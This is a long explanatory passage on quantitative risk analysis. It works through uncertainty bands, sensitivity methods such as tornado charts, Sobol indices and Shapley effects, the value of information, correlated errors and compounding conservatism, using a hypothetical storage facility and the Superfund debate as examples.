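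A wide band can be good enough for a decision when a much narrower one isn't. Doctors sometimes prescribe statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, to people whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is above 10%. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* points out that a range of 30% to 95% may be acceptable here, because all of it is above the threshold, while a range of 5% to 30% may not be, because it includes values on both sides. The Bureau of Reclamation similarly separates uncertainty, the range around an estimate, from confidence, which depends on whether new information could change the estimate enough to affect the decision.

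Narrowing a band further than the decision requires can take data from many more people. The paper on patients' risks considers a model that predicts foot ulcers in people with diabetes. With data from 453 people, the range for patients whose true risk is 49% is about 28% to 70%. Researchers would need 9,126 people to narrow every patient's range to 10 percentage points. But doctors would start preventive treatment at a risk of about 6%, so the smaller study is already enough to decide whether to treat most patients. If the treatment were so expensive or unpleasant that the threshold was 20%, the researchers might need about 1,224 people. The decision would remain uncertain for patients very close to the threshold unless the study were extremely large.

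The limit and the band must also cover the same period. Comparing the storage facility's one-year band, 0.02% to 4.4%, with the thirty-year limit of 5% would make the facility seem to pass under every assumption. An analyst can avoid this mistake by converting the limit into a hazard rate. A 5% chance over thirty years corresponds to about 0.0017 releases a year, which lies between the optimistic rate of 0.0002 and the pessimistic rate of 0.045.

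### Deciding when the band straddles the threshold

Relying on the central run alone can be misleading. *A framework for handling uncertainty in a large-scale programme* gives an animal disease example in which 15 out of 100 herds test positive and the authorities intervene only if more than 15% of all herds are infected. The best estimate is exactly 15%, so they would not intervene, even though the 95% confidence interval runs from 8.7% to 23.5%.

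When the estimates for a dam straddle a guideline, FERC considers whether the part of the range above it is significant enough to justify further action or study. For a band set by assumptions, the size of that part depends on whether the axis is linear or logarithmic. About 94% of the storage facility's band lies above 5% on a linear axis, compared with 56% on a logarithmic one. Neither figure is the probability that the risk exceeds 5%, so it is more useful to ask which assumptions put the risk above 5% and how believable they are.

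*A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways of deciding whether to limit exposure to a chemical. A regulator with a target risk limits exposure if the 5th percentile of the estimated risk is above the target, does nothing if the 95th percentile is at or below it, and otherwise asks for more tests. A regulator who weighs costs against benefits uses the average risk over the uncertainty and can always reach a decision. People remain exposed while the regulator waits for tests, and in the paper's illustrative calculations, the time a test takes has a significant effect on its value.

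The storage facility's owner could apply the target rule with the edges of the band instead of the percentiles, but this will usually leave more cases undecided because the edges put every input at its extreme. Weighing costs against benefits is harder because a band of assumptions doesn't provide an average risk. The owner can still calculate the hazard rate at which an action would pay for itself. Suppose a third safeguard would halve the hazard rate and a release would cost €10 million. The safeguard would save an expected €1,000 a year on the optimistic assumptions, €15,000 on the central ones and €225,000 on the pessimistic ones. At €500 a year, it would be worth buying on all three sets of assumptions. At €5,000 a year, it would pay for itself only if the hazard rate were above 0.001, so the owner would need to judge whether the true rate is likely to be that high.

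### When the width misleads

A band may be narrow only because people gave ranges that left out plausible extremes. Suppose a second analyst asks for likely values for the storage facility instead of plausible extremes. The answers are 0.08 to 0.12 for f, 0.15 to 0.25 for p1 and 0.12 to 0.18 for p2. The thirty-year band now runs from 4.2% to 15%, although the second analyst has no more information than the first.

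People don't always give wider ranges when they are asked to be more confident, though they should. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) describes a study in which software developers estimated how long their tasks would take and gave equally wide ranges whether they were supposed to be 90%, 75% or 50% confident. Teigen also notes that people find narrow ranges more informative and take them as a sign of knowledge, which gives experts a reason not to admit how unsure they are. A band can also be too narrow because the model leaves out ways for the event to happen.

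Widening the band by hand is sometimes the right correction, but people can be reluctant to do it. The Bureau of Reclamation stopped using a spreadsheet to calculate uncertainty bands automatically, partly because some users treated the results as objective scientific information and hesitated to change them, even when they didn't match what the team knew.

A wide band does not show that the risk is high. Suppose another expert thinks the second safeguard might fail only 5 times in 1,000, so the analyst lowers the low value of p2 from 0.05 to 0.005. The optimistic thirty-year risk falls from 0.6% to 0.06%, and the ratio of the pessimistic hazard rate to the optimistic one grows from 225 to 2,250. By that measure the band is ten times as wide, although the only change was a more optimistic estimate for one safeguard.

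## Finding which assumptions drive the width

Three uncertain inputs produce the storage facility's thirty-year band of 0.6% to 74%, but the band's edges don't show how much each input contributes. Analysts usually start with a tornado chart, which has one bar for each input. They take the central run, set one input to its low value and then its high value, and return it to its best guess before changing the next. Each bar spans the two results for its input, and the longest bar goes at the top, so the chart narrows downwards.

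| Input moved | Risk at its low value | Risk at its high value | Swing in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second safeguard, p2 | 3.0% | 23.7% | 20.7 |
| Triggering events, f | 3.5% | 20.1% | 16.6 |
| First safeguard, p1 | 4.4% | 16.5% | 12.1 |

A bar's length depends on how strongly the result responds to the input and on how wide the input's range is. In *Sensitivity Analysis* (2001), an appendix to its guidance on contaminated sites, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) measures the response with a sensitivity ratio, the percentage change in the result divided by the percentage change in the input. When a model only multiplies its inputs together, the ratio is 1 for all of them. Raising any one of f, p1 or p2 by 5% raises the facility's hazard rate by 5%, so the order of the bars depends only on the ranges.

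The ratio can mislead when it is used without the range, as EPA's worked example shows. Workers swallow a chemical in tap water and soil, and the number of days a year they are exposed has the highest ratio. But that input accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the result of a Monte Carlo simulation, because it doesn't vary much. The amount of water people drink and the fraction of the chemical they absorb from it account for about three-quarters. The number of years of exposure varies the most relative to its average, but it doesn't affect the result because it appears on both the top and the bottom of the formula and cancels out.

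An overconfident expert can therefore make an important input look minor. If the plausible values of p1 really ran from 0.05 to 0.80 instead of 0.10 to 0.40, its bar would run from 2.2% to 30% and move from the bottom of the chart to the top. People may also adjust ranges on purpose. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, note that regulated companies tend to exaggerate uncertainty to put off regulation, while regulators tend to play it down.

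A tornado chart also uses only the two ends of each range, so the flammable vapour described earlier would get a bar of zero length. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (Kozlova and Yeomans, 2026) describes an alternative, the spider chart, which plots the result at several values of each input and so can show a peak in the middle. But it changes every input by the same percentages, which rarely matches what people know about the inputs. For example, a change of 50% either way would cover far less than the full range of p2.

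### Why the bars don't add up to the band

The three swings add up to 49 percentage points, while the band is 73.5 points wide. They differ because the inputs interact, so changing two together has a different effect from the sum of changing each alone. Raising f to its high value multiplies the hazard rate by 2.5, and raising p1 doubles it. Made separately, these changes add 11.5 and 7.9 points to the central risk of 8.6%, and the sum would be 28%. Made together, they multiply the hazard rate by five and bring the risk to 36%, because there are more fires and the safeguard fails in a larger share of them.

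With all three inputs at their high values, the risk is 74%, but adding the three separate increases to the central run's 8.6% gives only 43%. Subtracting the three separate decreases from 8.6% gives an impossible −6.3%, while the optimistic set gives 0.6%.

Interaction can also make the band narrower than the sum of the bars. Over a hundred years, the three swings add up to 122 points, but the band is only 97 points wide. Setting any one input to its high value already brings the hundred-year risk to between 45% and 59%, so adding the three increases together would push the risk above 100%.

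The length of each bar also depends on the values of the other two inputs. The next table shows the result of moving each input across its full range while the other two stay at their optimistic, central or pessimistic values.

| Input moved | Others optimistic | Others central | Others pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second safeguard, p2 | 4.7 points | 20.7 points | 60.1 points |
| Triggering events, f | 3.1 points | 16.6 points | 54.6 points |
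| First safeguard, p1 | 1.8 points | 12.1 points | 45.4 points |

An owner who believes the optimistic values of f and p1 could reasonably treat the second safeguard as minor, but under the pessimistic values the risk is 14% or 74% depending on that safeguard. The order of the inputs stays the same here, but it can also change in a model that adds some inputs and multiplies others.

When the hazard rate is a plain product of its inputs, analysts can avoid the problem by measuring each swing as a ratio of hazard rates. Raising an input from its low value to its high value multiplies the hazard rate by 6.25 for f, 4 for p1 and 9 for p2, whatever the values of the other two. Together these ratios account for the whole band, since 6.25 × 4 × 9 = 225, the ratio of the pessimistic hazard rate to the optimistic one.

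### The case against moving one input at a time

Statisticians have long criticised one-at-a-time analysis, the method behind the tornado chart. Saltelli and Annoni explained the objection geometrically in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010). If the ranges of three inputs form the edges of a cube, each combination of values is a point in the cube, with the central run in the middle. Moving one input at a time reaches the middle of each face but never a corner. All the points tested lie within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, which fills about half of it. With ten inputs, the corresponding sphere fills only 0.25% of the ten-dimensional cube, so nearly all the combinations lie in a region that the analyst never tests.

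The optimistic and pessimistic sets are opposite corners of the cube, so they differ in every input. Saltelli and colleagues found that some researchers instead change one input at a time and take the lowest and highest results as their whole uncertainty range. For the storage facility, that method would give a range of 3.0% to 23.7%, less than a third as wide as the actual band.

The geometric argument is weaker when the analyst knows how the model behaves where it wasn't tested. Saltelli and colleagues accept one-at-a-time analysis for linear models, in which an input's effect is the same everywhere. The logarithm of the storage facility's hazard rate is linear in the logarithms of its inputs, so the three ratios were enough to reconstruct the band. But when Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 subject areas, they could confirm that the model was linear in only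 about 7% of them. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) gives a small example of a nonlinear model, a network of conditional probabilities in which the probability of a disease rises steeply when the probabilities of two positive tests rise together.

One-at-a-time analysis is still common. Of the 280 papers, 34% used it and 41% used global methods, which vary all the inputs together; the rest were unclear or had no sensitivity analysis. These papers were highly cited, so ordinary practice may well be worse. Kozlova and Yeomans looked at 131 papers on valuing flexibility in investment projects, such as the option to delay building a power plant. Two-thirds varied one input at a time, and only four used a global method.

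Changing one input at a time does have an advantage. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) points out that the changed input must have caused any change in the result, at least at that starting point. Complicated models are also less likely to crash when most inputs stay at familiar values. Saltelli and colleagues see this as a reason to use global methods instead, since a crash often exposes a mistake in the model. They also cite the economist Edward Leamer, who suggested that researchers avoid global methods because an honest calculation may give an inconveniently wide range.

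A compromise is to move two inputs at a time and plot the results as a heatmap, with one input on each axis and the risk as a colour. This shows how a pair interacts, but ten inputs make 45 pairs, and the analyst still won't see what happens when three or more change together.

### Dividing up the variance

Global methods usually start with a Monte Carlo simulation and then divide the variance of the results among the inputs. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The most common measures are the Sobol indices, which the mathematician Ilya Sobol introduced in 1993. With Y for the result and X for the input in question, the first-order index is:

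S = V[E(Y | X)] / V(Y)

Here E is an average and V a variance. To find S for p2, the analyst holds p2 at one value, averages the result over random values of f and p1, and repeats this for many values of p2. The variance of those averages, divided by the total variance, is S, the share that p2 explains by itself. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues, 2022) describes S as the average fraction by which the variance would fall if the true value of the input became known. In some cases, learning the true value can increase the variance. For example, if the second safeguard turns out to be very unreliable, the doubt about f and p1 matters more.

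The total index also includes the input's interactions with the others:

T = E[V(Y | all inputs except X)] / V(Y)

An input's total-effect index, T, is the fraction of the variance that would remain, on average, if every other input became known. If T equals the input's first-order index, S, the input doesn't interact with the others, and a gap between the two measures how much it does. Identifying which inputs it interacts with requires a separate index for every combination of inputs, which means seven indices for three inputs and 1,023 for ten.

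The logarithm of the storage facility's hazard rate is easy to handle, because it is a sum:

ln h = ln f + ln p1 + ln p2

If the three inputs are independent, the variance of the sum is the sum of their variances. Suppose each input has a lognormal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve, and the low and high values in the table are its 10th and 90th percentiles. On a bell curve, those percentiles are 2.563 standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation of ln p2 is ln(0.45/0.05)/2.563 = 0.857, and its variance is 0.735. The variances of ln f and ln p1 are 0.511 and 0.293, so the total is 1.539. Of this total, f contributes 33%, p1 19% and p2 48%, with no interactions.

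These shares would be the same if all the low and high values were the 5th and 95th percentiles, because the three variances would shrink by the same factor.

For the hazard rate itself, rather than its logarithm, the same distributions give different indices.

| Input | Share of variance, log hazard rate | First-order index, hazard rate | Total index, hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering events, f | 33% | 18% | 51% |
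| First safeguard, p1 | 19% | 9% | 32% |
| Second safeguard, p2 | 48% | 30% | 66% |

On this scale, the three inputs acting alone explain 57% of the variance, and interactions explain the other 43%. The total indices add to about 150% because an interaction between two inputs is counted in both inputs' totals. A statement such as "the second safeguard accounts for half the uncertainty" therefore means little unless the scale and the type of index are given.

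Most models have no such shortcuts, so analysts estimate the indices by simulation. Lo Piano and colleagues start from a method in which the analyst draws two tables of random input values, A and B, and runs the model on every row of A. For each input in turn, the analyst then replaces that input's column in A with the column from B and runs the model again. Each pair of runs differs only in that input, and half the average squared difference between the paired results estimates the numerator of the formula for T. With three inputs and 1,000 rows, this takes 4,000 runs, which is quick for the storage facility model but takes 4,000 hours of computing for a model that needs an hour per run.

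### When inputs go together

A badly trained crew would make both safeguards less reliable, so a high value of p1 may go with a high value of p2. Changing one input at a time then produces odd combinations. EPA gives the example of varying people's skin area from its minimum to its maximum while holding their weight at the average. For the storage facility, the tornado chart's bar for p1 would include a very poor first safeguard combined with an ordinary second one, which might rarely happen.

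Correlation also increases the variance of the log hazard rate by twice the product of the correlation and the two standard deviations. If ln p1 and ln p2 have a correlation of 0.5, this term is 2 × 0.5 × 0.541 × 0.857 = 0.464, and the total variance rises from 1.539 to 2.002. Nearly a quarter of the new total is due to the correlation between the safeguards and can't be attributed to either one alone.

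*High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) warns against reading Sobol indices as percentages of the variance when inputs depend on each other, as p1 and p2 do here. Learning p1 now also reveals something about p2, so the first-order index of p1 rises from 19% to 47%, and that of p2 rises to 64%. With 26% for f, the three add up to more than 100%. The total index of p1 falls to 11%, below its first-order index, because p1 adds less information once p2 is known.

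Shapley effects are one alternative, adapted from a game theory method for dividing a team's winnings among its members. An input's Shapley effect is its contribution averaged over every order in which the analyst could learn the inputs, and the effects always add up to 100%. For the facility with correlated safeguards, they are 25.5% for f, 29.0% for p1 and 45.5% for p2, so the first safeguard moves ahead of the triggering events. The drawback is that an input with little influence of its own can get credit for being correlated with an important one. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) shows that, in a linear model, two perfectly correlated inputs receive equal effects.

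### What settling an input would change

Settling p2 would narrow the band most, which matches the ranking in the tornado chart. If the owner could establish that p2 was exactly 0.15, the band would narrow from between 0.6% and 74% to between 1.8% and 36%. Fixing f at its best guess instead would give 1.5% to 42%, and fixing p1 would give 1.2% to 49%.

But this calculation assumes that the study will confirm the best guess. If the study found that p2 was 0.05, the band would run from 0.6% to 14%. If it found 0.45, the band would run from 5.3% to 74%, which is only about five percentage points narrower than before. The ratio of the highest to the lowest hazard rate would fall from 225 to 25 whatever the study found.

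The owner may care less about the width than about whether the risk exceeds the 5% limit above which the facility needs a third safeguard. The break-even value of an input is the value at which the result exactly meets such a limit. The 5% limit is equivalent to a hazard rate of 0.00171 a year, so with f and p1 at their best guesses, the break-even value of p2 is:

0.00171 / (0.10 × 0.20) = 0.0855

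So the experts no longer have to agree on a figure between 0.05 and 0.45. They only have to judge whether the second safeguard fails more than about one time in twelve when the first has already failed. An expert who estimates between 0.1 and 0.4 barely narrows the range but still answers that question, because the whole estimate lies above one in twelve (about 0.083).

The break-even value depends on the other inputs. With f and p1 at their pessimistic values, it drops to 0.017, which is below the lowest plausible value of p2, so the facility exceeds the limit even with the best plausible second safeguard. With both at their optimistic values, it rises to 0.43, and the facility meets the limit unless p2 is close to its highest plausible value. Kozlova and Yeomans found several studies that plot this kind of boundary in a diagram of decision regions. For the storage facility, the diagram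 could have f × p1 on one axis and p2 on the other, with a curve separating the combinations that need a third safeguard from those that don't.

With many inputs, the analyst can instead use Monte Carlo filtering, which involves sorting the simulated results into those above the limit and those below it, then comparing the input values in the two groups. If high values of p2 are much more common among the results above the limit, p2 matters to the decision. An input with similar values in both groups probably matters less, at least on its own.

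### The widest bar is not always the best thing to study

Research on an input is worth funding only if it can produce new information and that information could change a decision. The input with the longest bar may not meet both conditions.

Suppose the owner collects records from 50 similar facilities over ten years. At the best-guess rate, they would contain about 50 triggering events, enough to estimate f to within about 14% (one standard error). But the first safeguard would have failed in only about ten of those events, and the second in one or two of those ten. If the second failed once in ten, the 95% confidence interval for p2 would run from under 1% to about 45%, hardly narrower than the experts' range. The records would therefore greatly shorten the bar for f, the second longest in the tornado chart, but barely change the bar for p2, the longest. A realistic fire test might reveal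 more about p2, but it would cost much more.

More research usually can't reduce real differences between people or places, according to EPA's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997). But it can reduce doubt about an average. EPA's later guidance describes a polluted site where the average concentration in the soil contributes most to the uncertainty. With 25 soil samples, the upper end of the 90% interval for the risk to highly exposed people is 22 in a million. If 25 more samples had the same average and spread, it would fall to 9.5 in a million, just below a level of concern of 10 in a million, which would change the decision.

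The expected value of information is the average gain from deciding after learning an input's value instead of before. In the earlier example, a third safeguard would halve the hazard rate at a facility where a release costs €10 million. For simplicity, f and p1 are known to equal their best guesses, and p2 is equally likely to be 0.05, 0.15 or 0.45. The safeguard would then save an expected €5,000, €15,000 or €45,000 a year, an average of €21,667.

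If the safeguard costs €20,000 a year, an owner who has to decide now should buy it, for an average net gain of €1,667 a year. An owner who learned p2 first would buy it only if p2 were 0.45, which gives a net gain of €25,000 in one case out of three, or €8,333 on average. Knowing p2 is therefore worth up to €6,667 a year, and a study that leaves some doubt is worth less. If the safeguard costs €4,000 a year, the owner should buy it whatever the value of p2, so knowing p2 is worth nothing, even though it still has the longest bar.

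The tornado chart may leave out the assumption most worth studying. The band describes the facility as it stands, so the assumption that a third safeguard would halve the hazard rate has no effect on the band's width. With the other inputs at their best guesses, halving the rate would save €15,000 a year, while cutting it by a tenth would save €3,000. If the safeguard costs €5,000 a year, it is worth buying in the first case but not the second, so the owner would do better to find out how well it works than to narrow the band.

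## How much probability lies between the edges

The storage facility's thirty-year band runs from 0.6% to 74%. Statisticians call the probability that the true risk lies inside a band its coverage. The optimistic and pessimistic runs don't determine the coverage, because their inputs have no probabilities attached. To calculate it, the analyst has to decide how likely each input's true value is to fall within its range and whether errors in different inputs tend to go in the same direction, so the same band can have different coverage under different assumptions.

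Suppose the experts now give the low and high values as 10th and 90th percentiles, rather than as plausible extremes, so each range has an 80% chance of containing the input's true value. Assume that each input has a lognormal distribution, as it did when the analyst divided up the variance. Assume also that the inputs are independent, so learning that fires are more common than expected gives no reason to revise the estimates for the safeguards.

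The band then covers about 97%. Each best guess lies midway between its low and high values on a logarithmic scale (0.10 is 2.5 times 0.04, and 0.25 is 2.5 times 0.10), so it is also the median. The standard deviations of the logarithms are 0.715 for f, 0.541 for p1 and 0.857 for p2. With independent inputs the variances add up to 1.539, which makes the standard deviation of the log hazard rate 1.240. The pessimistic hazard rate, 0.045, is 15 times the central rate of 0.003, so its distance from the median in standard deviations is:

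ln 15 / 1.240 = 2.708 / 1.240 = 2.18

A bell curve has 98.5% of its probability below that point. The optimistic rate is one-fifteenth of the central rate, and the same calculation puts it at the 1.5th percentile.

The risk has about a 1.5% chance of lying above the upper edge. The chance that all three inputs exceed their high values is only 0.1% (10% × 10% × 10%), but the hazard rate can pass 0.045 without all three being that high. For example, with 0.3 triggering events a year and a second safeguard that fails 80 times in 100, it reaches 0.048 even if the first safeguard is no worse than the best guess.

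An owner who wants the middle 80% of the distribution needs a much narrower band. The 90th percentile lies 1.2816 standard deviations above the median, and 1.2816 × 1.240 = 1.590, so the band extends a factor of 4.9 on either side of the median. The hazard rate then runs from about 0.0006 to 0.0147 and the thirty-year risk from 1.8% to 36%. The analyst can get the same band by using each input's 23rd percentile in the optimistic run and its 77th in the pessimistic run. The pessimistic values would then be 0.17 for f, 0.30 for p1 and 0.29 for p2, instead of 0.25, 0.40 and 0.45.

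The lognormal distribution has no upper limit, so it gives p2 a 1.3% chance of exceeding 1, which is impossible for a probability. Capping p2 at 1 leaves the coverage at about 97%. When an input's high value is close to 1, the analyst should choose a distribution that stays between 0 and 1.

### When the inputs are wrong together

Now suppose that the three inputs rise and fall together perfectly. If fires turn out to be as frequent as their 90th percentile, both safeguards also turn out to be as unreliable as theirs. In this case the standard deviations add up, instead of the variances:

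0.715 + 0.541 + 0.857 = 2.113

The pessimistic hazard rate is 2.708 / 2.113 = 1.28 standard deviations above the median, which is the 90th percentile. The band covers 80% of the probability, the same as each input's range, because effectively only one unknown is left.

Partial correlation gives a coverage in between. If every pair of logarithms has a correlation of 0.5, the total variance is 3.002 and the band holds 88% of the probability. The next table also varies how much probability each range holds, but the band is 0.6% to 74% in every cell.

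| Chance that each range contains its input | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 between every pair | Perfectly together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (hard limits) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 99.5% | 96% | 90% |
| 80% | 97% | 88% | 80% |
| 65% | 89% | 75% | 65% |

The last row matters because experts' 80% ranges often contain the truth only about 65% of the time. An analyst who trusts the 80% ranges and assumes independence will report 97% coverage. If the ranges contain the truth only 65% of the time and the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the actual coverage is 75%.

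Correlations can also be negative. The engineers in the earlier example thought fires were frequent and safeguards were good, while the inspectors thought the opposite. If either group is broadly right, a high value of f goes with low values of p1 and p2. With a correlation of −0.5 between f and each of p1 and p2, again measured on logarithms, and none between p1 and p2, the band covers about 99.98% of the probability, because its edges combine values that rarely occur together.

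### Dependent events and dependent errors

Correlation between errors in the inputs is easy to confuse with dependence between events. The value of p2 already includes that dependence, which arises because a fire that defeats the first safeguard may also damage the second.

Errors are correlated when the same mistake affects several estimates. For example, one optimistic expert may have supplied all three inputs, or all the records may come from the best-run company in the industry. Correlation leaves the central run at 8.6% but changes the distribution around it.

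Two safeguards can fail independently even when the errors in their estimated failure rates are correlated. A sprinkler and a steel door might share no parts, power supply or staff, so that the failure of one has no effect on the other. But if the same optimistic salesman estimated both failure rates, both estimates are probably too low. Conversely, a fire might often disable two safeguards at once, while decades of records make the estimated probability of each failure so accurate that hardly any error remains to be correlated.

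Correlated errors affect more than the coverage. Suppose a plant has two pumps of the same design, and a failure of both causes an accident. Nobody knows whether the design fails 1% of the time or 19% of the time, and the two are equally likely, so the average is 10%. Given the true rate, the pumps fail independently. Multiplying the averages gives a 1% chance that both fail. But both pumps have the low rate or both have the high one, so the right calculation is:

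(0.01² + 0.19²) / 2 = 0.0181

The chance is nearly twice the product of the averages. Reactor analysts call this a state-of-knowledge correlation, and *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) devotes an appendix to it. A simulation has to draw one failure rate and use it for both pumps, because drawing a separate rate for each leaves the correlation out.

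Murray and colleagues' method for AI risk keeps some of this correlation because each draw takes all its inputs from the same expert, so a generally pessimistic expert's high values stay together. Picking a different expert for each input would mix pessimists with optimists and usually make the results look more certain.

Simulations commonly assume independence by default, but this isn't a cautious assumption. *Conservative Uncertainty Propagation in Environmental Risk Assessments* (1995) warns that a Monte Carlo simulation can be overly optimistic when the analyst has no information about correlations. Dhaene, Denuit and colleagues (2002) point out that assuming independence can also understate the chance of a very large total of insurance claims when the risks tend to rise together. They describe perfect dependence as a conservative choice when an actuary doesn't know how the risks are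 related.

For the storage facility, perfect dependence raises the 90th percentile of the thirty-year risk from 36% to 74%. Some odder patterns of dependence would give lower coverage than perfect dependence, with more than 20% of the probability outside the edges. Finding the lowest possible coverage requires methods that don't assume any particular pattern.

### What happens with more inputs

With independent inputs, the edges become less probable as the model grows. Suppose there are n inputs, and the logarithm of each has the same standard deviation, s. Setting every input to its 90th percentile moves the log of the result n × 1.2816 × s above its median. Because the variances add, the standard deviation of the log of the result is only √n × s. The result therefore lies this many standard deviations above the median:

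(n × 1.2816 × s) / (√n × s) = 1.2816 × √n

The next table shows which percentile that is. Its last two columns give the results as multiples of the central run when each input's 90th percentile is assumed to be twice its best guess.

| Inputs | Percentile reached with every input at its 90th | Result with every input at its 90th | Actual 90th percentile of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90th | 2 times | 2 times |
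| 2 | 96.5th | 4 times | 2.7 times |
| 3 | 98.7th | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 5 | 99.8th | 32 times | 4.7 times |
| 10 | 99.997th | 1,024 times | 9.0 times |

With ten inputs, the chance of a result above the pessimistic one is about 1 in 40,000. If experts give each smaller step as wide a range as they gave the original, splitting one step into several can therefore make the edges more extreme without adding any new information.

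The same arithmetic applies when oil companies estimate how much oil a field holds. According to AAPG Wiki, a reference site for petroleum geologists, multiplying the 90% values for a field's area, the thickness of its productive rock and the recovery gives the 98.7% value of the product, and multiplying the three 10% values gives the 1.3% value. These figures match the table's row for three inputs.

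Inputs rarely have equal spreads, and unequal ones compound less. The general formula multiplies 1.2816 by the ratio of the sum of the standard deviations to the square root of the sum of their squares. That ratio is √n when all the spreads are equal and close to 1 when a single input dominates. For the storage facility it is 1.70, close to the maximum of 1.73 for three inputs. If instead one input's high value were 100 times its low value and the other two ranges each spanned a factor of only 1.5, the pessimistic hazard rate would still be 100 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 225 times the optimistic one. With the same central run, the band would look identical but would cover about 87% of the probability instead of 97%.

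### The dispute over toxic-waste sites

In the 1990s, this arithmetic became part of a US debate about how thoroughly to clean up polluted land. Superfund, the federal programme for hazardous-waste sites, estimated people's exposure by multiplying factors such as the concentration of a chemical in the soil, the amount of soil a child swallows and the number of years a family stays. Assessors chose cautious values for several of these factors.

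Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, argued that the values EPA told assessors to use compounded into a much stricter standard than the agency's own policy required, which led to more demanding clean-ups. EPA had decided that no more than 5% to 10% of the exposed population should face a risk above the clean-up goal.

Poulter (1998), in *Monte Carlo Simulation in Environmental Risk Assessment*, reports an example in which New Jersey's environmental department used upper-bound values for three exposure factors to estimate the cancer risk from swallowing soil that contained chloroform. The department's estimate was 8.3 in a million. A Monte Carlo simulation put the 95th percentile at 0.95 in a million, almost nine times lower. Part of the reason is that the children who eat the most soil are unlikely to eat only the most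 contaminated soil.

Two short papers then worked out how strong the effect is. Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, showed that when a model multiplies independent inputs, setting each to the same upper percentile gives a result at a higher percentile. How much higher depends on the number of inputs, their relative uncertainties and the percentile chosen. Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, compared two ways of measuring the gap. One is the percentile that the cautious result reaches in the simulated distribution. The other is a ratio:

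F = (result with every input at its jth percentile) / (jth percentile of the result)

For the New Jersey example, F is about 8.7 if the three upper-bound values were 95th percentiles. For the storage facility with independent inputs, the cautious result reaches the 98.5th percentile, and F is 0.045 / 0.0147, or about 3.1. If every input were known to within a few per cent, the cautious result would still reach a very high percentile, but F would be close to 1, so the extra caution would barely raise the estimate. F also depends on which quantity the analyst estimates. If it is the thirty-year probability instead of the hazard rate, F is only 74% / 36%, or about 2.1, because a probability can't rise above 100%.

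When Cullen applied the measures to five published simulations, conservatism compounded dramatically in some and much less in others. Poulter found similarly mixed results in the literature. Cautious estimates often exceeded the 95th percentile, sometimes by a factor of a hundred or more, but Roy Smith studied an actual Superfund site and found that EPA's method came close to the 95th percentile.

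EPA's reply to its critics explains part of the variation. The staff paper *An Examination of EPA Risk Assessment Principles and Practices* (EPA 2004) addresses the claim that multiplying two 95th percentiles gives a result above the 99th percentile, and multiplying three gives one above the 99.9th. EPA accepted this reasoning for inputs with the same spread and shape. (For lognormal inputs the exact figures are the 99.0th and 99.8th percentiles, so the critics slightly overstated the second.) But real inputs differ in spread. The concentration of a chemical might vary a thousandfold, while breathing rates vary by 25% either way. If an assessor uses an average concentration and 95th percentiles for everything else, the result will be close to the average, because concentration accounts for most of the variation. Superfund assessors do roughly this, combining a cautious estimate of the average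 concentration with high values for one or more of the less variable inputs.

That defence works only where the assessor has left the dominant input near its average. EPA conceded that without a detailed uncertainty analysis, nobody can tell where an estimate lies in the plausible range. It had already published guidance on such analyses, *Risk Assessment Guidance for Superfund* (2001), which describes a tiered approach for deciding how much modelling a site needs.

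Finkel (1994), in *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, gave a separate reply on behalf of some members of a National Academies committee, that a regulator may want the cautious answer. Any estimate made under uncertainty may be too high or too low, and a conservative regulator chooses to err by spending more money per life saved rather than by saving fewer lives for the money. Other members objected in a second appendix to the committee's report that EPA's cancer estimates were already meant to be plausible upper bounds, and they didn't want value judgments to play a larger part in the science.

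Caution in some inputs may also make up for things that the analyst left out or underestimated. *Revising the Revisionists* (1989) questions whether risk assessments are systematically too cautious. For the storage facility, overconfident ranges and correlated errors together cut the band's coverage from 97% to 75%, which shows how an offset could work. But nobody chose the size of that offset, and although compounding grows with the number of inputs in the model, there is no reason for the omissions to grow at the same rate. An analyst who wants a margin for omissions can add one explicitly and state its size.

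Adding upper-bound risks overstates the total much less than multiplying cautious inputs does. Cogliano (1997), in *Plausible Upper Bounds*, looked at four cases in which assessors added the upper-bound cancer risks of several chemicals. As the number of chemicals grew, the total became an increasingly improbable value for the overall risk, but it did not end up far from the likely risk. If ten chemicals each have an upper bound of twice the best guess, the upper bounds add up to twice the sum of the best guesses, whereas multiplying the upper bounds of ten inputs with the same ranges gives 1,024 times the central result.

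Many of the simulated distributions in the Superfund debate describe differences between people, so the 95th percentile is the risk to someone more exposed than 95% of the population. The storage facility, by contrast, has one true hazard rate, and the percentiles describe how strongly the analyst believes the rate is below a given value. The arithmetic of compounding is the same in both cases.

### Three candidates for a single number

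People often want a single number from a band. For the storage facility, with 10th and 90th percentiles and independent lognormal inputs, three obvious choices for that number differ widely.

| Number | Thirty-year risk | How the analyst gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Central run | 8.6% | Enter every best guess |
| Average | 15% | Average the risk over the uncertainty in the inputs |
| Midpoint | 37% | Add the edges of the band and divide by two |

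The central run is also the median here, so the true risk is as likely to be above 8.6% as below it. This is because the ranges are symmetric on a logarithmic scale, which won't be true of every model.

The right number for a bet on whether the release will happen is the average of all the possible risks, weighted by how probable each is. If the analyst knew the true risk, a ticket that pays €100 if the facility has a release within thirty years would be worth €1 for each percentage point. The analyst doesn't know it, but the weighted average is 14.6%, so the ticket is worth €14.60. Someone who holds these beliefs and sells the ticket for €8.60, because the central run gave 8.6%, should expect to lose €6.

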